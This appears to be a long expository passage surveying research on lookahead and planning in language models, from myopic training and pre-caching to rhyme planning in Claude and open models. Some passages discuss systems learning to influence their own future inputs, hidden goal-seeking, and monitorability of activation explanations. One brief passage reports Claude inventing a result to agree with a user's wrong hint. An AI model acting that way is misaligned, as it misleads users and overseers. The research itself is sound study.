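Pre-caching and breadcrumbs don't cover every case. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) asked how a model learns to compute features that are unnecessary for the best possible prediction of the next token. They add a source of training signal, which they call circuit sharing, that Wu and colleagues did not analyze.

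Circuit sharing happens because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. Suppose a model at position 15 needs to know which token has been most frequent so far. Training adjusts the weights to compute this, and the same weights also compute it at position 5, where it doesn't help predict the next token. Training did not put the information there to help predict later tokens.

Rofin and colleagues pick one hidden state, at position $i$ and some layer, and split the whole gradient according to its route. Let $L_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ the same loss with the gradient blocked at the chosen hidden state. Then

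$$\text{direct} = \nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{sg}}$$

$$\text{pre-cached} = \sum_{j>i} \big(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}\big)$$

$$\text{shared} = \sum_j \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}$$

The full gradient is the sum of three parts. The direct part passes through the chosen hidden state to the next-token prediction at that position, the pre-cached part passes through that state to later predictions, and the shared part does not pass through it.

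To find out which part of the gradient produced a given feature, they train a model, fit a probe for the feature, and then repeat the training run exactly, with the same random seed and data order. At each step of the second run, they calculate how far each part moves the feature towards its final form. The method requires two full training runs, so they use it only on small networks, including one trained on the board game Othello.

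One toy task shows how much pre-caching can help. The model reads ten random tokens and then has to produce the token that most often came right after an "A". The natural solution is to mark each token that follows an "A" and then count the marked tokens. The marks are useless until the counting starts. Models with ordinary training averaged at least 99 percent accuracy, while myopic models averaged 76 percent.

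Rofin and colleagues also trained a four-layer language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Its loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. That gap of 0.76 is six times the gap for GPT-2, a much larger network. Training lasted only 1,000 steps, so the myopic version may simply have been learning more slowly. Still, the result suggests that the myopia gap doesn't depend on model size alone. Wu and colleagues point out that it depends on the model and the data together.

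The small model did not need pre-caching for grammar. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well with either kind of training. Among the features tested, only how far through the original story a token came was an exception. The model had to estimate this from a 64-token excerpt, and in the middle layers the feature came more from the pre-cached part of the gradient than from the direct part.

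### Preparation and lookahead come apart

Repeating the training of a large model was too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used an approximation on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states into thousands of features, gave them 16,384 features from layer 15. They removed each feature at a position $i$ where it was highly active and measured how much the model's predictions changed over the next tokens. With $d_j$ for the change in the prediction of token $j$, they calculate

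$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

A feature $w$ with a low $Q$ mainly affects the next token, and one with a high $Q$ mainly affects later tokens. The analysis covered the 14,565 features whose removal made a noticeable difference. Their values of $Q$ ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000, and features related to code, mathematics or the structure of text were especially common at both extremes. The feature with the highest value was for programming terms, particularly class and method definitions. This makes sense, since detecting the start of a method definition would matter more for the following lines than for the next symbol.

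They then tested whether high-$Q$ features are what make later tokens predictable. Much as in *Future Lens*, they trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one from a hidden state, and checked which features the maps relied on. If lookahead came mainly from pre-caching, the maps should have relied more on high-$Q$ features. Instead, reliance on a feature was negatively correlated with its $Q$ at every distance, so features that mainly served the next token contributed more to lookahead than pre-cached ones did.

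Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis. If so, much of the information a decoder extracts about later tokens would be there because similar information helps predict neighbouring tokens. For example, knowing that a passage is about New York helps predict both the next word and the fifth word after it.

Wu and colleagues treated the growing myopia gap in Pythia as a sign that larger models plan for the future. The largest Pythia model is about the same size as Gemma 2 2B, and both studies find some pre-caching at that size, but in Gemma the features behind such a gap are mostly not the ones that predict future tokens. A larger model can prepare more by tracking the structure of a program or storing intermediate results, without choosing later words any earlier. Rofin and colleagues studied one layer of one model, so they did not test whether the balance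 between these two kinds of features changes with size, and their results do not contradict the growth in the gap.

$Q$ also describes how a feature works in the finished model, and Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't establish what produced the feature throughout training. The linear maps have to work on all kinds of text, so they would probably miss a feature that matters a great deal in a few rare situations. A feature that stores the rhyme word for the end of a line could be one of these. The correlation is good evidence about lookahead on average, but it can't rule out planning in particular kinds of text.

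Lookahead can also occur without pre-caching, when a model needs a later token to choose the next one. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a puzzle that requires this. Several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write out the one that ends at a given goal. To choose the first step correctly, it has to trace the path back from the goal. All of that lookahead helps the model predict the next token, so even myopic training would reward it.

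### The term that is missing from the loss

All of these experiments test whether a model prepares to predict later text. Planning over outcomes in the world would also require the model to choose a word because of its effects. Whether pre-training rewards this depends on the model's inputs during training.

Bachmann and Nagarajan warn against confusing the way a model writes, from its own earlier output, with the way it is trained. Under teacher forcing the input always comes from the record, and the objective for a prompt $p$ and a recorded response $r$ is to maximise

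$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \log P_\theta(r_i \mid p, r_{<i})\Big]$$

where $r_{<i}$ is the recorded response before token $i$.

Now return to "open the window". The computation at the first position could affect the loss at the second in two ways: through the hidden states $h_1$, which the second position can read, or through the token that becomes the second input. Teacher forcing leaves only the hidden states. If the model had expected "a" instead of "the", it would pay for that in $\ell_1$, but the second position would still receive "the". In symbols, with $\theta_1$ for the weights as used at the first position,

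$$\frac{d\ell_2}{d\theta_1} = \frac{\partial \ell_2}{\partial h_1}\,\frac{\partial h_1}{\partial \theta_1} + \underbrace{\text{effect through } x_2}_{=\,0}$$

The first term rewards preparing for later tokens. The second term would reward choosing a token for its effect on what follows, but it is zero because $x_2$ comes from the record.

It would not be zero if the model supplied its own second token. Let $q_\theta(a)$ be the probability that the model writes token $a$. The average second loss would then be $\sum_a q_\theta(a)\,\ell_2(h_1, a)$, and its gradient would include

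$$\sum_a \ell_2(h_1, a)\,\nabla_\theta\, q_\theta(a)$$

This term makes a token more likely when it leads to a low loss later.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose half of all recorded texts that begin "The window is" continue with "shut" and a full stop. The other half continue with "very" and one of four adjectives, each equally often. What follows "shut" is therefore easier to predict than what follows "very". Let $q$ be the probability the model gives to "shut", and suppose its second prediction, of what follows "shut" or "very", is as good as possible.

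Under teacher forcing, the average second loss is $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \ln 4 \approx 0.69$ whatever $q$ is, because half of the records contain "very". Raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.9 only raises the first loss, from 0.69 to 1.20, so the best value is 0.5, the true frequency. If the model had to continue from its own output, the average second loss would be $(1-q)\ln 4$, which falls from 0.69 to 0.14 as $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Training on that loss would teach the model to write "shut" because "shut" makes the rest of the text easier to predict.

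When a model trains on recorded text, its predictions can't change the next word or the events the text describes. A text may record that one person asked for a window to be opened and another person opened it. Training rewards the model for representing how such requests work, because that helps it predict the reply. But the reply was recorded before training began, and the loss doesn't measure whether a window opens because of what the model writes.

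*How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls pre-training "consequence-blind", and distinguishes this from training that ignores later tokens. Pre-training rewards a model for accuracy over the whole sequence, but not for making the sequence easier to predict. Post-training that scores a model on its own output can add that reward.

### What an absent incentive leaves open

The argument shows that pre-training does not reward choosing words for their effects. A model that has only been pre-trained could still come to choose words this way for other reasons, so the argument doesn't rule out a world target.

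A model can lack a trait that training rewards, or have one that training doesn't reward. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path puzzle, training rewards lookahead, but the model doesn't learn it. Teacher forcing reveals the correct path one step at a time, so after the first step the model can copy each next point from the list of connections without knowing the goal. It learns this shortcut, and the remaining training signal is too weak to teach it the first step. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested two types of network, and both failed even on new puzzles of the same kind as the training puzzles.

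Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied the opposite danger, that a system learns to influence its own future inputs without anyone intending it. They describe the incentive to do this as absent when a system learns from a fixed set of independent examples, as in standard supervised learning theory. They also note that removing the incentive does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally.

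Their experiments show how easily a system can learn to make its later predictions easier. In one, a system has to predict two numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. However, guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable at the next step, and so easier to predict. Systems trained in the ordinary way still guessed zero. The researchers then trained several systems side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. These systems often learned to make the worse guess for the later benefit, although success was measured in the same way. A language model's training loss is therefore not the only possible source of such an incentive. If developers keep or discard models according to what happens after release, that selection can also favour models for the consequences of their outputs.

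Imitation is a more ordinary route, because the people who wrote the recorded text often chose their words to have an effect. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a model with no incentive to influence anything will still predict the actions of people who seek power, and will write those actions when it generates text. The post argues that the power would be for the simulated person and not for the model. That may be so, but it is a claim about the model's internal workings, and we can't confirm it from the training objective. We also can't use the objective to rule out the kind of inner search that Hubinger and colleagues described, which would pursue a target that training never specified.

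Circuit sharing shows on a small scale that training can produce a feature at a position where nothing rewards it. Even a simple feature therefore can't be assumed absent from a position just because nothing rewards it there. Circuit sharing doesn't show that goals arise in the same way.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to base a safety argument on the missing incentive, but find that it is not enough on its own. They require that training depend only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions, and that results after release not influence the choice of later models. Given these conditions and some further assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The most important assumption is that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated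 wrong answers and nothing in training pushes towards that coordination.

They don't extend this conclusion to today's language models, because they think training on human text plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives. Their own design therefore relabels most sources as records that somebody made a claim, so that a person's goals become something to explain rather than copy. Ordinary pre-training has no such step, so there is less reason to assume that a model would learn to choose words for their effects only by a rare accident.

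Training data now includes text that language models wrote. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that this partly undermines the assumption that the data are independent of a model's behaviour. A model's output today might become a later model's training text. The gradient still contains no term for this effect, but a model that recognised the connection would be predicting text that its own choices could affect.

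*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a November 2023 follow-up to a paper by Krueger and colleagues, proposes a direct test using a game in which cooperating lowers the reward now and raises it at the next step. Researchers would train a language model on immediate reward alone. If the model kept cooperating, it would be acting as though later consequences mattered to it. According to the post, this would be fairly strong evidence of a dangerous model, but a model may also cooperate because it is imitating people in its training data who behave that way.

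## Rhyme words chosen before the line is written in Claude models

Averages over ordinary text, like those of Rofin and colleagues, could miss a feature that matters in only a few kinds of writing. Rhyming verse is a good place to look for such a feature, because a writer who ignores the rhyme until the end of a line may find that no rhyming word fits. The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from a single couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

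Claude could have written the rhyming line by choosing each word as it came and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or by picking the rhyme first and writing a line that led to it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers expected the first method and had set out to show that the model did not plan.

### Tracing "rabbit" back to the line break

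Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph, which maps the features inside a model that contributed to a particular output word. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated computations, so they trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce what Claude's small per-position networks compute. The transcoder has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features represent something recognisable, such as a word or a rhyme sound, and researchers label them by reading passages in which they are active.

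To build a graph for one prompt, the researchers replace the per-position networks with the transcoder, keep Claude's own attention patterns, and add a correction for the transcoder's errors. They then trace back from the output word to find which features at which positions made it more likely, which features activated those, and so on back to the prompt. They discard minor contributions and group the remaining features by meaning.

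The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break after "grab it", before the model had written any of the second line. Features on "it" activated features for the sounds "eet", "it" and "et". These activated features for two words that could end the next line, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features at the line break then contributed to features at the end of the second line that make the model write "rabbit".

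Lindsey and colleagues made another graph for "like", the fourth word of the line. The same "rabbit" features appeared in it and activated comparison features, which are usually active before phrases such as "like a". In Hanna and Ameisen's terms, this would be backward planning.

An attribution graph describes the substitute network, so Lindsey and colleagues treat the graph as a hypothesis about Claude. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to the line break when producing the last word. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successful ones.

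### Replacing the planned word

The researchers tested whether Claude chooses a rhyme word before writing the line by changing the model's internal features. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit", and the words leading up to it also changed. When they injected a "green" feature from another poem, the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". They sampled the second line 500 times per experiment to estimate the probability of each final word.

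They also tried the same intervention at different tokens, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green" each time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. Suppression could do little elsewhere, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the line break. But injecting "green" could have worked at any position. If the injection only made the model more likely to write "green" soon afterwards, its effect should not have depended so strongly on the line break.

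Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that this test used one poem and that Lindsey and colleagues give no figure for their steering strength. Jacopin also argues that an effect at a single position is not enough to show planning, because improvisation would explain it equally well if that position came just before the last word. The evidence for planning is that the position where steering has an effect comes before the line begins, and that features for the rhyme word are already active there.

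In a broader test on a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position, and the model ended its line with that word in 70 percent of cases. After the line "The silver moon casts its gentle light,", the model had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Another "rabbit" example ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal more than the spelling.

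The 70 percent figure measures the effect of injecting a feature, not how often the model plans without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may lack features for some words, or the model may not always plan.

### Turning a hidden state into text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues returned to the same couplet in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), using a later and more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. Their method turns a hidden state into a short English description, then tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone.

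A natural language autoencoder consists of two networks that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state $h$ in the place where a token would normally go, and writes a description $z$ of four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector $R(z)$. Training tries to make this vector as close as possible to the original hidden state, by reducing the loss

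$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|h - R(z)\|^2\big]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the round trip by how much of the variation among hidden states survives it,

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

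where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average would score 0 and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders for Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both networks on pairs of hidden states and summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. During later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to that style.

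For those summaries, Opus 4.5 received a piece of text and had to list the features a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbalizer therefore started out describing every hidden state in terms of expected text. It might well have described a plan to amuse someone in the same way, so the wording of its descriptions is poor evidence that the model's target is text.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

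At the line break after "grab it", the verbalizer's description of Opus 4.6's hidden state repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. One passage suggested that the verse would continue "Because he was a greedy rabbit".

To test whether this reflected a plan, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and left the rest alone. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two vectors, $\Delta = R(z_{\text{edit}}) - R(z_{\text{orig}})$. They then added this difference to the model's hidden state at the line break, in one layer:

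$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the length of the added vector relative to the hidden state. At $\alpha = 0.5$ and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50 percent. Even at edit strengths that eliminated "rabbit", fewer than 80 percent of the completions ended in either "mouse" or "house", partly because some of the text became incoherent. One completion ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers conclude that the edit did not create a fully coherent alternative plan.

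This is weaker evidence than the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The edited description contained the words "mouse" and "house", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the added vector might have promoted "mouse" in general. They also report an experiment on rewards in which they measured a different word from the one they edited. They steered only at the line break, so the result doesn't show whether the vector would have worked as well elsewhere.

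In a stricter test on Opus 4.6, the researchers replaced the whole hidden state at the line break with the reconstruction from the edited description, instead of adding the difference between the two vectors. The model's behaviour did not change. They suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too imperfect. The same replacement did consistently produce "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. So the new method supports the original finding more strongly in Haiku than in Opus 4.6.

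### Invented detail in the descriptions

The description of the hidden state at the line break also quoted a phrase, "Wearing my white jacket", that is not in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents this as an example of a known problem, which is that the verbalizer invents details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several token positions.

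*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. In the autoencoders' descriptions, 76 to 93 percent of the claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders by the same recipe, this share rose as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their own training.

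Lek and colleagues compared each claim with the text the model had already read, so these percentages don't measure how often a description of a plan is wrong. A correct report that Claude was about to write "rabbit" would probably count as unsupported, because the first line doesn't mention a rabbit.

A more basic problem is that a description can be good enough to rebuild a hidden state without being true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare this to a phrase that picks out an object but says nothing correct about what the object does. Two experiments support them:

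- In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 blog post, researchers started an autoencoder for the open model Qwen2.5-7B on entirely implausible statements. After training, it reconstructed hidden states nearly as well as one with a normal start, although 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible.
- In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers tested whether the descriptions could single out a true account of a hidden state. The true account won all 320 comparisons with accounts of other hidden states. Against fluent rivals that contained one, two or four false claims, it won only 56 to 64 percent of the time.

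Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final phase of training in which another language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Because the judge can only check claims against the text, this training can't directly correct a false claim about what the model is planning.

Šekrst and Geld also discuss the change from "rabbit" to "mouse". They accept that editing the words moved the reconstructed vector, but argue that only the steering could show what the hidden state does. The description was therefore useful for finding a plan to test, but the evidence that Opus 4.6 had such a plan is the change in its rhymes.

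### Why improvisation fails as an explanation

Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the rhyme word before it began the line, and changing that representation changed both the last word and the words leading up to it. These results rule out that the model wrote this couplet word by word and selected a rhyme only at the end.

In the 25 poems, the injected word usually ended the line, even when the first line had nothing to do with rabbits or the colour green. This suggests that the "rabbit" features do more than record the subject of a poem whose first line mentions a carrot. Features that set only the subject would make a rabbit likely to appear somewhere in the poem, but would not place the word at the end of the line. In the much smaller open models that Jacopin tested, by contrast, steering at the line break often made the injected word the first word of the line and left the rhyme unchanged.

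Lindsey and colleagues therefore have good reason to call this planning. In their discussion, they go further and write that models "use these goal representations internally to select for goal-maximizing behavior". The goal here is the word "rabbit", and maximising it means writing a line that can plausibly end with that word.

A plan whose end point is a word in the text accounts for every rhyme result in both studies. With such a plan, suppressing "rabbit" should let the other candidate take over, and it did. Injecting "green" should produce a line that leads to "green", whether or not it rhymes, and editing the plan to "mouse" should produce lines about a mouse. The interventions each removed or replaced one planned word, and the studies measured only the resulting word or the wording around it.

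### Could the rhyme be for a reader?

Someone might object that a rhyme has a purpose outside the text. People write couplets to amuse others, and a line about a starving rabbit is funnier than one about a bad habit. If Claude chose "rabbit" to entertain the reader, the word was only a means to an outcome in the world, the reader's enjoyment.

The experiments neither support nor refute the idea that the model chooses rhyme words by predicting a reader's reaction. The prompt was a heading and a line of verse, and it mentioned no reader. No experiment varied who would read the poem or what that person would enjoy, and none measured the poem's effect on anyone. The path that Lindsey and colleagues traced runs from the sound of "grab it" to the words that rhyme with it, without a step that predicts a reader's reaction. Their graphs leave out much of what the model computes, so such a step could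 exist undetected.

The lines ending in "green" are weak evidence against the objection. They break the rhyme, and a model that chose its words for their effect on a reader would have had a whole line in which to return to a rhyming word. Instead, the model wrote towards "green". The evidence is weak because the injected feature may have been strong enough to override any check on how the line would affect a reader.

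Claude may well rhyme partly because people enjoy rhymes. Poets wrote them for that reason, and post-training may have rewarded verse that people liked. But this explains how the model acquired the ability, not what it computes when it writes a line.

The descriptions of Opus 4.6's hidden state mention a joke and a "humorous punchline pattern". These phrases do little to support the objection, because they describe a kind of text, and the verbalizer had learned to describe expected text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also left them unchanged when they edited the rabbit. If they had changed "humorous" to "solemn" and the model had written a sadder line, that would have shown that the expected tone affects the words, but not that the model was trying to amuse or sadden anyone.

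Lindsey and colleagues give a second example of working backwards, this one involving a user. When someone asked for help with a hard maths problem and supplied an incorrect hint, Claude sometimes invented an intermediate result that would lead to the hinted answer. Anthropic describes the resulting argument as "designed to agree with the user". But the target the researchers traced was the hinted answer, which was already in the prompt, and a model can work towards that answer without predicting whether the user will be pleased.

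A model that chose its words to delight a reader would still have to rhyme. Like a model that aimed only at the rhyme, it could represent "rabbit" at the line break and write towards it, so suppressing "rabbit" or injecting "green" could have the same effects in both models.

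## Rhyme and grammar experiments in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they can't repeat the experiments in which it chose rhyme words in advance. But they can run similar experiments on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Four studies from 2026 did this and reached different conclusions about how common planning is.

Maar and colleagues call lookahead "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as one billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found that even a model with 14 billion parameters seldom plans several words ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found rhyme information at the line break in several models, but only one of the fourteen tested used it. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) studied how two small models settle on a rhyme and found the same pattern when the models recall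 facts.

### What counts as a plan

Maar et al. and Hanna and Ameisen both require forward and backward planning. Suppose a model writes some words before a target word $t$. If it plans forward, changing an early hidden state to represent another word, $t'$, should make it write $t'$ instead. Hanna and Ameisen also require the target to lie beyond the next token.

For backward planning, the same change must also lead the model to write different words in between, $c'$, and these must suit the new target better than the old words did:

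$$P(t' \mid c') > P(t' \mid c)$$

The changed words must lead up to the new rhyme, because almost any disturbance to a hidden state can change the wording. One of Maar and colleagues' examples seems to meet this condition. After a first line ending in "brick", Gemma 2 9B favoured a second line ending "enduring every trick". When the researchers steered it towards words that rhyme with "rain", it favoured "enduring sun and rain". The words "sun and" lead to "rain" far better than "every" does.

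### "An" before "accountant"

The shortest plan that can meet both conditions is two words long. To write "an accountant", a model needs some information about the noun before it writes the article. Hanna and Ameisen tested five open Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". About three quarters of the answers needed "a". All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but the two smallest wrote "a" every time, and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it.

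The researchers then traced the features behind each answer, using transcoders much like those in the Claude study. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at "is", and they activated other features that make the model write "an". Setting the noun features to zero made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying its noun features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Where "a" was correct, neither zeroing nor multiplying the noun features had much effect, probably because the model's general preference for "a" is enough to produce it.

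A simpler explanation is that the vector for "accountant" happens to resemble the one for "an", so strengthening one strengthens the other. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by freezing all the other features, so that the noun features could affect the output only directly. Most of the effect disappeared, so it must depend on the features in between.

Another possible explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. The paper offers evidence against this from prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" or "are" before it writes the number. The larger models got this right, but the smallest ones still wrote "there are 1 dog" even though they could work out the number.

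This is good evidence of backward planning across two words, but the ability did not carry over reliably to other tasks. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model wrote "la" in more than 60 percent of the cases that needed it, and changing the noun features had little effect. When Hanna and Ameisen used the English noun features to steer models midway through children's stories, the noun often appeared, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. They conclude that these models learn to plan for one kind of task at a time.

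Maar and colleagues ran a similar test with questions whose answers take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". When they steered at the end of the question, the balance between "a" and "an" shifted in the expected direction in all 23 of their models. This need not conflict with the failure of the smallest Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's test, which measured whether a model chooses the right article unaided, not whether a steering vector can change its choice. Maar and colleagues also selected questions that small models could answer, and began each prompt with two examples, "a bicycle" and "an airplane".

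Their vector may also encode the article itself. Questions answered by "an eye" and questions answered by "a heart" differ in both the upcoming article and the noun, so the average difference between the two sets will include both.

A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B handles this problem better. Maar and colleagues gave the model the prompt "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" When they steered it towards the answer "1", it wrote "is" in 93 percent of samples and "1" in 58 percent. When they put "is" into the prompt without steering, it never wrote "1". The steering vector must therefore have carried information about the number as well as the verb. This was one of the prompts with the largest effects, and steering worked much less well on others.

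### Changing the rhyme

For their main experiment, Maar and colleagues chose ten families of rhyming words, such as words that rhyme with "light". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family. The researchers used 85 of these to compute steering vectors and the other 20 for testing. They studied Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Apart from the weakest rhymers, the models used the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed with the first line without steering. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

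Hanna and Ameisen got a weaker result with Qwen-3. They collected 985 first lines and looked for features at the end of each line that represent its rhyme sound. They then suppressed those features and strongly activated the ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. Without any intervention, the larger model produced a correct rhyme only about 60 percent of the time, so 40 percent is better than it sounds.

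The hidden state at the end of the first line controls the rhyme, but this alone is weak evidence of a plan, because the hidden state at a word has to represent that word, including how it sounds. If researchers replace that sound, the model will later rhyme with the replacement, even if it doesn't start choosing a rhyme until it reaches the rhyming word. Similarly, a poet who misheard "wing" as "white" would write a line that rhymed with "white", whether or not they had planned the line.

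The circuits that Hanna and Ameisen traced suggest that Qwen-3 mostly selects the rhyme late in the second line. There is little sign of a plan when the line begins. Shortly before the end, features that signal the approaching end of a line become active, and attention heads then retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. When the researchers strengthened these features early in the line, the rhyme came more than two tokens too soon, and sometimes the model rhymed repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

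### Does the line fit the new rhyme?

The case for planning in couplets therefore depends on whether the earlier words in the second line make the rhyme more likely. Maar and colleagues tested this by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then letting the model supply a new last word. Nothing in the prompt then specifies a rhyme, so if the model still tends to choose a word that rhymes with the deleted line, the remaining words must make that choice more likely.

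All 23 models did this more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often words from the other rhyme families appeared. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

Subject matter could explain some of this. A line that follows "a bird's wing" is likely to be about birds, and a line about birds may well end in "sing" without any planning. The steering experiments partly control for this, because the first line stays the same and only the vector changes. But words that rhyme can also share a theme, as "night", "light" and "bright" do, so a vector averaged over lines that end in such words may introduce the theme along with the sound.

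Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and left the steering on while the model completed two versions of the second line, each missing its last word. One version had been written under steering and the other without it. If the wording written under steering had set up the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often when completing that version. It produced the rhyme about equally often with both, even though steering had changed the wording, and in the larger models had changed it more than random sampling did.

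This test may be too strict. While the steering is on, it pushes the model toward the new rhyme whatever the earlier words are, which could hide a small contribution from those words. When the researchers turned the steering off, the models completed the steered lines with the original rhyme about 60 percent of the time, compared with nearly 100 percent for the original lines. The difference could mean that the wording of the original lines helped set up their rhyme, but the figure for the original lines is inflated because the researchers included only couplets in which the model rhymed successfully.

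Hanna and Ameisen did find signs of shorter plans. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote it, often where the word completed a phrase such as "in the night". When they used these features to steer models in children's stories, some outputs led up to the word naturally, as in "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only 10 percent of outputs contained the word, remained coherent and adapted the words before it to fit.

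Maar and colleagues also found that steering towards a particular word was harder than steering towards a sound. When they tried to steer models towards either "light" or "night", which rhyme, the probability changed by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma 3 27B. Most of these open models seem to carry forward a rhyme sound more than a chosen word, whereas the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it represented specific candidates such as "rabbit".

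### Where the model keeps the rhyme

The line break is a useful place to look for a plan because a newline has no sound of its own. If the hidden state at the newline controls the second line's rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme there before it began that line.

Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict the rhyme word from hidden states in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, the probes were clearly more accurate at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. The rhyme word came eight tokens after the line break on average. On ordinary text, probes for a token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the information in the couplets is not simply a general feature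 of hidden states.

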